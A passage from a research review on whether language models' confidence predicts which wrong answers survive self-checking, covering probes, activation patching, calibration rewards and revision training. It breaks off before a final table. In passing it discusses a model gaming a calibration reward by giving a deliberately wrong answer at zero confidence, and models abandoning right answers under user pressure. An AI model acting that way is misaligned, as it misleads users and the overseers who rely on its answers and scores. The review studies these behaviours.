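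None of these studies tests whether confidence in the first candidate predicts a later change. Kang and colleagues recorded when each answer changed but not the model's confidence, while *The Cost of Reasoning* records confidence only in the answer that won. Researchers could combine the two methods by stopping each trace at its first candidate, measuring the model's confidence in it, and letting the original trace run on. They could then calculate an AUROC for how well confidence predicts which wrong candidates survive. Stopping a trace seems to rarely change the answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped successful traces at a candidate and asked for a final answer, the model gave a different one less than 0.5% of the time.

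### Newer models and hidden reasoning

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven newer models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. They compared the first and final answers within each trace and, unlike Kang and colleagues, report correction rates directly. These are six of the models:

| Model | Visible trace (characters per puzzle) | Accuracy, all puzzles | Final accuracy, compared traces | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
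|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 105 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 310 | 27.5% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,492 | 47.8% | 42.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,311 | 57.2% | 58.4% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 13,898 | 41.2% | 86.4% | 15.8% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 19,205 | 48.2% | 55.3% | 11.8% | 5.3% |

The eleven models corrected between 3.1% and 22.8% of their wrong first answers. They also changed between 0% and 11.1% of their right first answers to wrong ones.

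The rates cover only traces whose first and final answers could be compared, and for some models these traces are few or unusual. Doubao 2.1 Pro was right in 86.4% of these traces, compared with 41.2% of all the puzzles. Its percentages are consistent with 3 corrections among 19 errors. Qwen 3.8 Max's percentages are consistent with 23 corrections among 101 errors, so its higher correction rate is more reliable.

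Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces in which it explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better answers or evidence that they didn't then use. Doubao 2.1 Pro failed to use 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

Guo and colleagues also restarted some traces from the point where the model had noticed a conflict, with or without its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the models kept the wrong answer significantly less often, but they found the right answer only a little more often. The earlier reasoning thus seems to help errors persist, which resembles the choice-supportive bias in Gemma's advice experiment.

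For several closed models, the visible text is too short for this kind of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol showed 105 characters per puzzle, or about one sentence. Developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning or show only a summary of it. If a model tries an answer in its hidden reasoning, rejects it and mentions only the replacement, an outside researcher will record the replacement as the first answer and miss the correction. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ partly because their traces are available unaltered. Access matters even more for measuring confidence, because researchers can't stop a trace at its first candidate answer if they can't see it.

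## Evidence from internal signals and small perturbations

Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can read the numbers that the network computes at every token, and can change them to see how the output changes. This lets them test whether the model contains information about which errors will survive reflection that isn't captured by its confidence.

### Probes and patching

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a list of numbers that depends only on that token and the ones before it. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 numbers. Suppose a self-check prompt contains "Your answer: Virgil van Dijk", then a line break, then the request to verify. The activation at the line break can reflect the question and the answer, but not the request.

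The probes in this research are linear. Researchers fit a weight for each number in the activation $h$, so that the weighted sum predicts an outcome such as whether the model later changed its answer:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b)}}.$$

For example, if the activation had three numbers instead of 5,376, values of (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) with weights of (1.2, 0.4, 0.3) and $b = 0$ would give a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Researchers then test the probe on questions they didn't use to fit it. A probe that works on these questions shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

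Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information in a particular activation to judge an answer. Researchers run a prompt normally and save its activations. They run it again with the answer masked, so that the model can't judge it, and copy one saved activation into this second run. If the model's judgement recovers, that activation carried information the model can use. In ablation, researchers instead replace one activation in a normal run with an average over many prompts and check whether the judgement gets worse.

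### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its confidence while answering or only when a user asks for it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, tested both possibilities, mostly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. They found a confidence signal at the line break after the answer, before any part of the prompt had asked for a rating. At this position, adding the pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence questions raised Gemma's rating, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Neither pattern had any effect when added one token later.

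To check whether the line break simply encoded the answer, the researchers copied its activation from a question that Gemma had rated low into one that Gemma had rated high. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. It fell by more than when the copied activation came from another question with a high rating.

The signal also contains information beyond token-level confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, whereas a probe at the line break explained 38%. In another comparison in the paper, the probe explained about 75%. The activation at the token just before the answer determines the answer's first token, but perturbing that token did not change the ratings. These results fit the second-order account of confidence described earlier.

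### What the signal predicts about errors

A rating is one choice among ten phrases, so it may lose much of what the network has computed. In their self-check study, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the line break at layer 30 and compared them with everything Gemma expressed openly: token-level confidence, stated confidence and, once Gemma had given its verdict, the strength of that verdict. These are the AUROCs among its wrong trivia answers:

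| Outcome | Errors | Stated confidence | Strength of verdict | Overt signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: rejected or endorsed | 1,764 | 0.703 | – | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Answer changed or kept | 1,764 | 0.657 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Endorsed, then changed or kept | 1,224 | – | – | 0.556 | 0.867 |
| New answer right or wrong | 856 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.921 for changed answers is only slightly higher than the 0.907 from the strength of the verdict alone. Over all answers, right and wrong, the verdict probe's score has a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, so the signal at the line break largely predicts the verdict Gemma is about to give. The result is interesting because this signal comes before the verdict. Stated confidence also comes before the verdict, but it reaches only 0.657. Gemma's internal signal therefore predicted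 which errors it would drop much better than its stated confidence did.

Gemma also changed some of the errors it had endorsed, and predicting which ones is a harder test. The overt signals hardly predicted them, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.867. This is the best evidence that the network carries information about whether an error will persist beyond what the verdict reveals.

The comparison favours the probe because Kumaran and colleagues fitted thousands of weights to the outcome itself, whereas a confidence rating is a single number that Gemma produced for another purpose. A high AUROC means that a researcher can extract the information, not that Gemma could report it if asked in a better way.

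It was much harder to predict whether a new answer would be right, even for the probe. Its AUROC was 0.614, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 on 856 cases, so the effect is probably real but too small to be useful for deciding which answers are worth revising.

The probe may also be detecting that Gemma usually gets a question right, rather than that it can correct a particular error. A second attempt at such questions should succeed more often. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for this using the share of right answers among 20 further samples, and the probe still improved their predictions. However, the AUROC in that test was already 0.915 without the probe. No measure predicts nearly as well which changed errors become right answers, so the test apparently included questions that Gemma had answered correctly at first. It therefore doesn't establish what the probe detects when the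 first answer is wrong.

Success was easier to predict in other settings. The success probe's AUROC was 0.679 for Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia, against 0.575 for the overt signals, and 0.862 for Gemma on the neutral MNLI items, where the overt signals were at chance. But a success probe trained on trivia scored only 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on trivia, so there is no evidence of a general signal that an error is correctable. The verdict probe scored 0.934 when trained on MNLI and tested on trivia, but only 0.587 when trained on trivia and tested on MNLI.

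### Restoring and removing the signal

For the patching experiments, Kumaran and colleagues measured how well Gemma's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with the statistic

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of zero. The last column below translates each value into the share of wrong answers that a model would endorse if it endorsed 95% of right ones. That 95% is an assumption made for illustration.

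| Condition (1,000 questions) | $d'$ | Wrong answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1.17 | 68% |
| Answer blotted out | 0.09 | 94% |
| Blotted out, line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Blotted out, last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 | 66% |
| Last answer token ablated at layer 27 | 0.82 | 80% |
| Last answer token and line break ablated at layer 27 | 0.31 | 91% |

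Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the token after it recovered none, although a probe can also predict the coming verdict from that token. A probe alone therefore can't establish that a model uses a signal.

Yet when Kumaran and colleagues ablated the signal at the line break in a normal run, $d'$ barely changed, moving by at most 0.06 at any layer. They conclude that the last token of the answer carries the same signal, and that either copy is enough. The joint ablation supports this conclusion, because ablating the line break does extra damage once the other copy is impaired. Stated confidence is less robust to this kind of ablation, which partly disrupted Gemma's ratings in the earlier study.

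Kumaran and colleagues measured how these interventions changed Gemma's verdict, but did not test whether restoring the signal makes Gemma revise an answer, or revise it correctly. The case that the signal affects whether errors persist therefore depends on the verdict's strong influence on the second answer in this design. The restored activation may also have contained some information about the answer itself. Copying activations between questions addressed this problem for ratings, but the self-check study has no equivalent test for verdicts.

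### Errors on questions a model can answer

An internal signal can help a model correct an error only if the model has the right answer available. Two related papers, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), look for confident errors that models make even when they have the right answer available. Both test open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

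A model counted as knowing an answer only if it gave that answer in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The models in *HACK* met this standard on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one-third of the Natural Questions. The researchers then put the known questions into different prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. Another is a misspelt story about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds ordinary requests and instructions to be accurate.

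The models now answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model and prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it named the Arctic fox.

*HACK* also tests whether the six-out-of-six rule identifies questions whose answers the models know. Simhi and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the pattern typical of right answers, which adds no facts. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had failed six times. The two groups clearly differ, though most errors in both remained.

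The rule is more lenient than it sounds, because a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first becomes 0.36/0.46 = 0.78, and five samples will all produce it 29% of the time. Greedy decoding produces it every time. The model may therefore favour some "known" answers only moderately, and a new prompt could easily change them.

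### How many of these errors are confident

Both papers measure confidence in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. The first two are forms of token-level confidence, and the third is related to sampling agreement. An error counts as confident above the threshold

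$$T^* = \arg\min_t \bigl(\#\{\text{errors above } t\} + \#\{\text{right answers below } t\}\bigr),$$

calculated with equal numbers of errors and right answers. In other words, the threshold is the point that best separates the two groups.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were confident by this standard, and *HACK* found 9% to 43%. Confident errors were a much smaller share of all the questions the models knew. Mistral-7B got about 9% of its known Natural Questions wrong under ordinary requests, and about 40% of those errors were confident by first-token probability, so it made confident errors on roughly 4% of known questions. On TriviaQA, the share was below 1%.

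An answer can also count as "confident" at a fairly low probability. For Mistral-7B with the child's prompt, the threshold was 0.5. The model's most confident errors had higher probabilities after post-training. About 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, whereas about 20% of the base model's reached 0.5.

Confident errors tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of questions that a model got confidently wrong under two prompts, and measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36% for confident errors and 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. If each prompt produced 100 confident errors, the two sets would share about 53 questions, compared with about 15 for random sets.

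This is a kind of persistence, but not persistence under reflection, because the model answers each question without access to its earlier answer. The overlap also counts questions, so the two wrong answers may differ. Chance is a weak baseline because any stable property of a question would make the errors that share it recur together, and the probability of an answer's first token is fairly stable.

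A comparison of several methods for catching errors in *HACK* comes closer to reflection because it includes a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its answer. Simhi and colleagues scored this prompt together with another prompting method. The pair caught the smallest share of confident errors and had the largest gap between that share and its scores on general measures. Probes of internal activity did better, especially when their training data contained extra confident errors.

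So reflection may work less well on errors with high token-level confidence. That would conflict with the self-check of Gemma 3 27B, where token-level confidence did not predict which errors survived. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the general measures include performance on right answers and the averages mix two prompts. The studies also cover different kinds of errors, since most of Gemma's were probably on questions it could not reliably answer.

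### Whether confident errors are sensitive to noise

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) considers the possibility that a model can be wrong, confident and stable, meaning that the error survives small changes such as rewording a few words. The paper illustrates this with a simple system that settles into a resting state. Suppose a number $z$ changes at each step to $0.5z + 1$. It approaches 2 from any starting point, and if pushed to 3, it returns through 2.5 and 2.25. If the system answers "Yes" whenever $z$ is above zero and the correct answer is "No", small pushes will never correct it.

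To look for such errors, Okutomi put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to GPT-4.1 mini and counted an answer as confident if the model stated a confidence of at least 0.8. He then ran 40 questions with confident errors and 40 with confident right answers through three open models. He added random noise to the numbers that represent the input, and measured sensitivity as

$$S = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{noisy}} - h_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert},$$

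the distance that the last token's activation moved, divided by the size of the noise $\epsilon$. If confident errors were fragile, their questions should have a higher $S$.

| Model | Confident right answers | Confident errors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | +0.30 (−0.65 to +1.28) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | +0.29 (−0.70 to +1.22) |
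| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to +0.32) |

There was no clear difference in any model, and a smaller check that reworded the questions gave a similar result. However, the errors came from GPT-4.1 mini, while sensitivity was measured in other models. Qwen may correctly answer or guess at a question that GPT-4.1 mini got confidently wrong. The overlap between models is probably low, since in *HACK*, among questions whose answers two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Okutomi acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate the open models' own confident errors.

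The samples are also too small to show that the groups are equally sensitive. For Llama, the top of the interval corresponds to a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference that large would separate confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of about 0.65. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as that of stated confidence on persistence in Gemma's self-check.

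Asking the models to criticise themselves before answering reduced their overall sensitivity, from 16.97 to 10.15 in Llama and from 4.51 to 4.13 in Qwen. Okutomi takes this as a sign of greater stability, not of better calibration. But the drop may not reflect greater stability either. If the noise covers the whole prompt, a longer prompt increases $\lVert \epsilon \rVert$ and spreads the noise over more tokens, which could lower $S$ by itself.

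### Letting the model abstain

Okutomi also gave GPT-4.1 mini the same questions with an instruction that allowed it to abstain when a question was too vague. Another instruction added a self-critical check before the model decided whether to answer. The counts here are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Instruction | Answered | Right | Wrong | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 532 | 340 | 192 | 112 |
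| May abstain | 227 | 169 | 58 | 15 |
| Must criticise itself, may abstain | 304 | 205 | 99 | 34 |

Confident errors fell from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8% with plain permission to abstain and to 6.4% with self-criticism, but the model also gave far fewer right answers. Plain permission removed 97 confident errors and 171 right answers, leaving only 42.7% of the questions answered. Self-criticism removed 78 confident errors and 135 right answers, leaving 57.1% answered.

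Self-criticism led to 77 more answers and a net gain of 36 correct ones, about what random guessing would add on yes-or-no questions, so it did not make the model more selective than plain permission did. Okutomi scored the answers with a squared error like the Brier score, counting an abstention as a confidence of 0.5. Self-criticism improved the score most for medical statistics and worsened it most for technical standards.

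The model answered under each instruction separately and did not reconsider an earlier answer, so the drop from 112 confident errors to 15 does not show that such errors are easy to correct. A confident error can also disappear from the last column without being corrected, if the model abstains or repeats the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Errors below the threshold fell less, from 80 to 43 under one instruction and 65 under another, perhaps because some confident errors moved below it.

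### Why stability under noise is not survival under reflection

Okutomi's measure of sensitivity records how far an activation moves, so it can be high even when the answer never changes. Suppose the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last activation, with weights $w$. Noise that shifts the activation by $\delta$ then changes this preference by $w \cdot \delta$. A large shift at right angles to $w$ leaves the preference unchanged, while a small shift along $w$ can reverse a narrow preference.

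An answer that survives every small perturbation may still be rejected on reflection, because a self-check, unlike added noise, changes the task. The model is given its finished answer and asked a different question. With greedy decoding, Gemma 3 27B would repeat its wrong trivia answers if given the same prompts, but it rejected 31% of them in the self-check.

Reflection can also preserve a fragile answer. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B kept some answers after neutral advice only because they were shown to it. It would have changed those answers in a new attempt.

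A direct test would need errors from a single model. Researchers could measure how readily each wrong answer changes under noise and under rewording, then ask the model to check the answer, and calculate whether the two measurements predict which errors it keeps. Gemma's 1,764 trivia errors would be a good place to start, because Kumaran and colleagues have already recorded which ones it kept.

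## What happens when confidence is trained or used to trigger revision

Most of the experiments so far studied a model's existing confidence and revision habits. Researchers have also tried to change both, by writing prompts that make revision depend on confidence and by training models further.

### Telling a model to revise only when it is unsure

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that self-checks often lowered accuracy. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) attributed this to prompts that tell a model to find problems in its answer, which can make it doubt a correct one. Their "If-or-Else" prompt tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and to update it otherwise. If the answer changes, a further prompt notes that the two answers differ and asks for the best one. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of arithmetic, factual questions, sports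 knowledge and letter manipulation.

| Model | First answers | "Find problems" | If-or-Else | If-or-Else and further prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The full procedure raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and test, with average gains per model of 0.5 to 3.4 points. The If-or-Else prompt alone raised accuracy in 16 and lowered it in two.

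Li and colleagues also counted how answers changed for the later GPT-3.5 on two sets of arithmetic problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Converting their counts into shares of right and wrong first answers shows where the improvement came from:

| | GSM8K, "Find problems" | GSM8K, If-or-Else | SVAMP, "Find problems" | SVAMP, If-or-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 8.6% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
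| Errors corrected | 21% | 18% | 32% | 23% |
| Errors repeated unchanged | 50% | 62% | 46% | 61% |

The If-or-Else prompt corrected fewer errors than the prompt to find problems. It still gave higher accuracy, because it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones and the model started with about four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

One would expect this from the rule, because a model can follow an instruction about its confidence even when that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it is 95% confident in both "Weghorst" and "Virgil van Dijk", following the rule means keeping both.

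Revising only unconfident answers can leave most errors in place. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 ten times on 100 GSM8K problems and used sampling agreement to divide the problems into 87 confident and 13 unconfident ones. Accuracy was 83% on the confident problems and 28% on the others, but the confident group was so much larger that it still contained about 15 of the 24 errors. Asking the model to find mistakes in its answers raised accuracy on the unconfident problems to 39% but lowered it on the confident ones to 77%. Revising only the unconfident answers therefore raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 77.1%, and would have raised it to only 85% even if every revision had been right.

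The If-or-Else experiments don't show that the model consulted its confidence. The prompt may simply have made it more likely to keep any answer, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with a neutral request to answer again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, made a similar comparison with Llama-3-8B. They asked the question again, used a prompt that encouraged confidence, or used one that encouraged criticism. These are averages over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

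| Prompt | Right answers kept | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% |
| Encourage criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% |

The confidence prompt halved the correction rate. Combined with the accuracy of the first answers, these rates give it a final accuracy of 75.9% on GSM8K, 62.3% on MMLU and 63.2% on BoolQ, compared with 78.1%, 64.0% and 64.8% for asking again. This is not an exact replication of Li and colleagues' work, because the wording and the model differ, but it suggests that their prompt looked good partly because they compared it with a harmful one.

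*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* reports a similar result for a prompt that tells the model to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, the prompt turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2 and cut the rate of new errors from 2% to zero. If the model lost no right answers, this gain means it corrected errors on only about 0.2% of the questions and left nearly all its errors in place.

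### Choosing a confidence threshold

Software can apply the same rule without relying on the model to follow it, by requesting a revision whenever confidence is below a threshold. The invented model from the start gave 20 answers at a confidence of 0.55 (5 right), 30 at 0.75 (18 right) and 50 at 0.95 (45 right). Suppose a revision corrects 25% of errors and makes 10% of right answers wrong, whatever the confidence.

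| Answers revised | Errors caught | Confident errors missed | Right answers put at risk | Expected change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 (20 answers) | 15 | 17 | 5 | +3.25 |
| Below 0.8 (50 answers) | 27 | 5 | 23 | +4.45 |
| All 100 | 32 | 0 | 68 | +1.20 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.8, although it leaves the five errors at 0.95 unrevised. Revising the 50 most confident answers as well would correct 1.25 errors on average but make 4.5 right answers wrong. The break-even rule gives the same result, because at these rates revision helps only groups of answers that are less than 71% accurate. The best policy can therefore be to leave confident answers unrevised, even though any errors among them will persist.

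With the threshold at 0.8, the model revises 27 errors and corrects 6.75 of them. About 20 remain uncorrected, four times as many as the threshold missed. A better trigger would not help with these 20, because the model already revises them. Gemma's stated confidence hardly predicted which revisions would succeed, so lowering the threshold would not reliably select the errors the model can fix.

The example assumes that revision works equally well at every level of confidence. If the model lost only 2% of its right answers at 0.95, revising that group would correct 1.25 answers and lose 0.9, a small net gain. Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing how often the model corrects wrong answers and abandons right ones at each level of confidence, and most of the studies described above do not report these rates.

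Overconfidence can make a confidence threshold useless. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) warns that when software routes answers by stated confidence, a confidently wrong answer passes the filter meant to catch it. Raising the threshold can help if the model's confidences are all too high but still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but no threshold can separate the two if the model states 95% for everything.

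### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a model in exactly that state, because the usual reward counts only whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misstated confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

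where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer at 95% earns 0.9975, a wrong one at 95% earns −0.9025, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward also favours accuracy.

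With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. RLCR prevents this by also rewarding accuracy. The deliberately wrong answer then scores zero, while an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right, given at 20% confidence, scores 0.04 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that some calibration penalties lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest answer would average −0.30 and the deliberately wrong one would still score zero.

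They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
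|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained only to get answers right, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as would happen if it claimed near-certainty on every question. Training with RLCR gave almost the same accuracy and much better calibration, though its ECE of 0.21 on the other tests is still large.

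The higher AUROC matters more for deciding which answers to revise. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.69, a threshold that catches half of the errors would also flag 24% of the right answers. Out of 100 HotpotQA answers, it would catch 19 errors and put 15 right answers at risk. At an AUROC of 0.50, catching half of the errors would put about 31 right answers at risk.

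Other teams have had mixed success with this reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is the same formula written differently. The reward lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, mainly by making the model less confident in its wrong answers, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train confidence with reinforcement learning. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. One possible reason is that the training method, GRPO, which RLCR also uses, learns from differences among attempts at the same question. If every attempt states about 92%, there are few lower ratings to reward. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting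 point reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.031. The paper cautions that the team tuned the reinforcement learning runs only lightly.

### Whether calibration training changes revision

Damani and colleagues did not test revision in their main experiments. Their model writes its answer first, then an analysis of what could be wrong, then its confidence. In the HotpotQA prompt, they tell the model not to suggest fixes. The model can therefore earn a good reward if it identifies a serious problem in a wrong answer, states 10% confidence and leaves the answer unchanged.

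When the trained model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote. This can replace a wrong answer with a better one, but only if the better answer is among the samples. The model could still state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. After training, confidence rose more on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. This is better than the result in *The Cost of Reasoning*, where a different measure, token-level confidence, grew at a similar rate for right and wrong answers. But in *CALIBER*'s examples of errors, the model becomes less confident and still gives the wrong answer.

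Training a model on its errors can lower its confidence in them without teaching it to correct them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the model's own wrong responses in the training data with low confidence targets, but excludes their reasoning and answers from the training signal so the model doesn't learn to imitate them. This teaches the model to label errors as doubtful, but the training includes no examples of replacing them.

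The closest test of revision after calibration training is in *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for fine-tuning models to express calibrated confidence in words. When the researchers asked models to refine their answers on HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, the accuracy of the model trained with ConfTuner changed the most on both. This is some evidence that better-calibrated models revise better, but a change in overall accuracy does not show whether confident errors became easier to correct. In another test, the researchers sent a model's 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for refinement. Accuracy improved more when they selected those answers using ConfTuner's confidence scores than when they used the original model's, but GPT-4o, a stronger model, made the corrections.

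*CAMEL* (2026) trains a reward model, which judges other models' responses, to give a quick verdict and to reflect further when its confidence in that verdict is low. Training lowered the model's confidence overall, which would send more cases to reflection if the threshold stayed the same. Reflection corrected more verdicts on the harder of two tests, but the quick verdicts there were also less accurate, so the share of errors it corrected may not have been higher.

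Evidence is lacking partly because developers of these rewards have had other goals. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier reinforcement learning work optimised the calibration of a single output, not of an agent's eventual success over a long task. A direct test would compare models trained with and without a calibration reward, ask both to reconsider their answers, and calculate correction and cave rates at each level of confidence.

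### Training models to keep right answers and fix wrong ones

Training can also target revision directly. Yang and colleagues use "critique score" for a model's correction rate and "confidence level" for the share of right answers it keeps, though that share does not measure how sure the model is.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one of four datasets. The first paired questions with right answers. The second showed right answers and taught the model to keep them, and the third showed wrong answers and taught the model to replace them. The fourth mixed examples from the second and third.

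| Training examples | GSM8K kept | GSM8K corrected | MMLU kept | MMLU corrected | BoolQ kept | BoolQ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 17.7% | 70.3% | 28.6% | 75.8% | 42.8% |
| Keep right answers | 94.6% | 8.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| Replace wrong answers | 80.5% | 23.2% | 5.1% | 47.6% | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| Mixture | 89.9% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 24.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

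On BoolQ, a model trained only on examples that contained a wrong answer corrected 98.9% of its errors but also reversed 98.7% of its right answers, so it had not learned to recognise errors. Always switching was enough to succeed on those training examples, just as always keeping the answer was enough when every example contained a right one.

Neither rule works with a mixture of examples. The model trained on the mixture changed 57.8% of its wrong BoolQ answers and 16.3% of its right ones, a gap of 41.5 points, compared with 18.6 points after ordinary training. Switching always corrects an error on a yes-or-no question, so the larger gap means the model had become better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

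The mixture gave the highest accuracy after revision on all three tests, at 44.2%, 55.5% and 74.0%. These figures also exceed the accuracy of first answers after ordinary training (39.3%, 48.6% and 63.6%), so the gains did not come just from starting lower. But only on BoolQ did the model clearly improve at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. The correction rate hardly changed on GSM8K and fell by 4.6 points on MMLU, so on those two tests the model gained mainly by keeping more of its right answers.

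On BoolQ, as Yang and colleagues increased the share of examples of keeping an answer, the model kept more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones. Accuracy after revision peaked when these examples made up about 40% of the mixture. Yang and colleagues did not measure stated or token-level confidence, so it is unclear whether the mixture helped the model correct confident errors or only those it already doubted.

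### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A model trained to resist pushback may also ignore good reasons to change its mind. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in four open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user either supplied a reference note supporting the right answer or presented the note's content as their own opinion.

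Before further training, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, averaged over four tests. They corrected 54% to 64% of their errors when given the reference note. Presenting the same information as the user's opinion lowered the correction rate by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the models responded to the apparent source as well as the content.

Ma and colleagues then used DPO, with pairs of responses that taught each model to keep right answers under pressure. They also tried training on these pairs together with pairs that rewarded updating on evidence. The table shows how the rates changed for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

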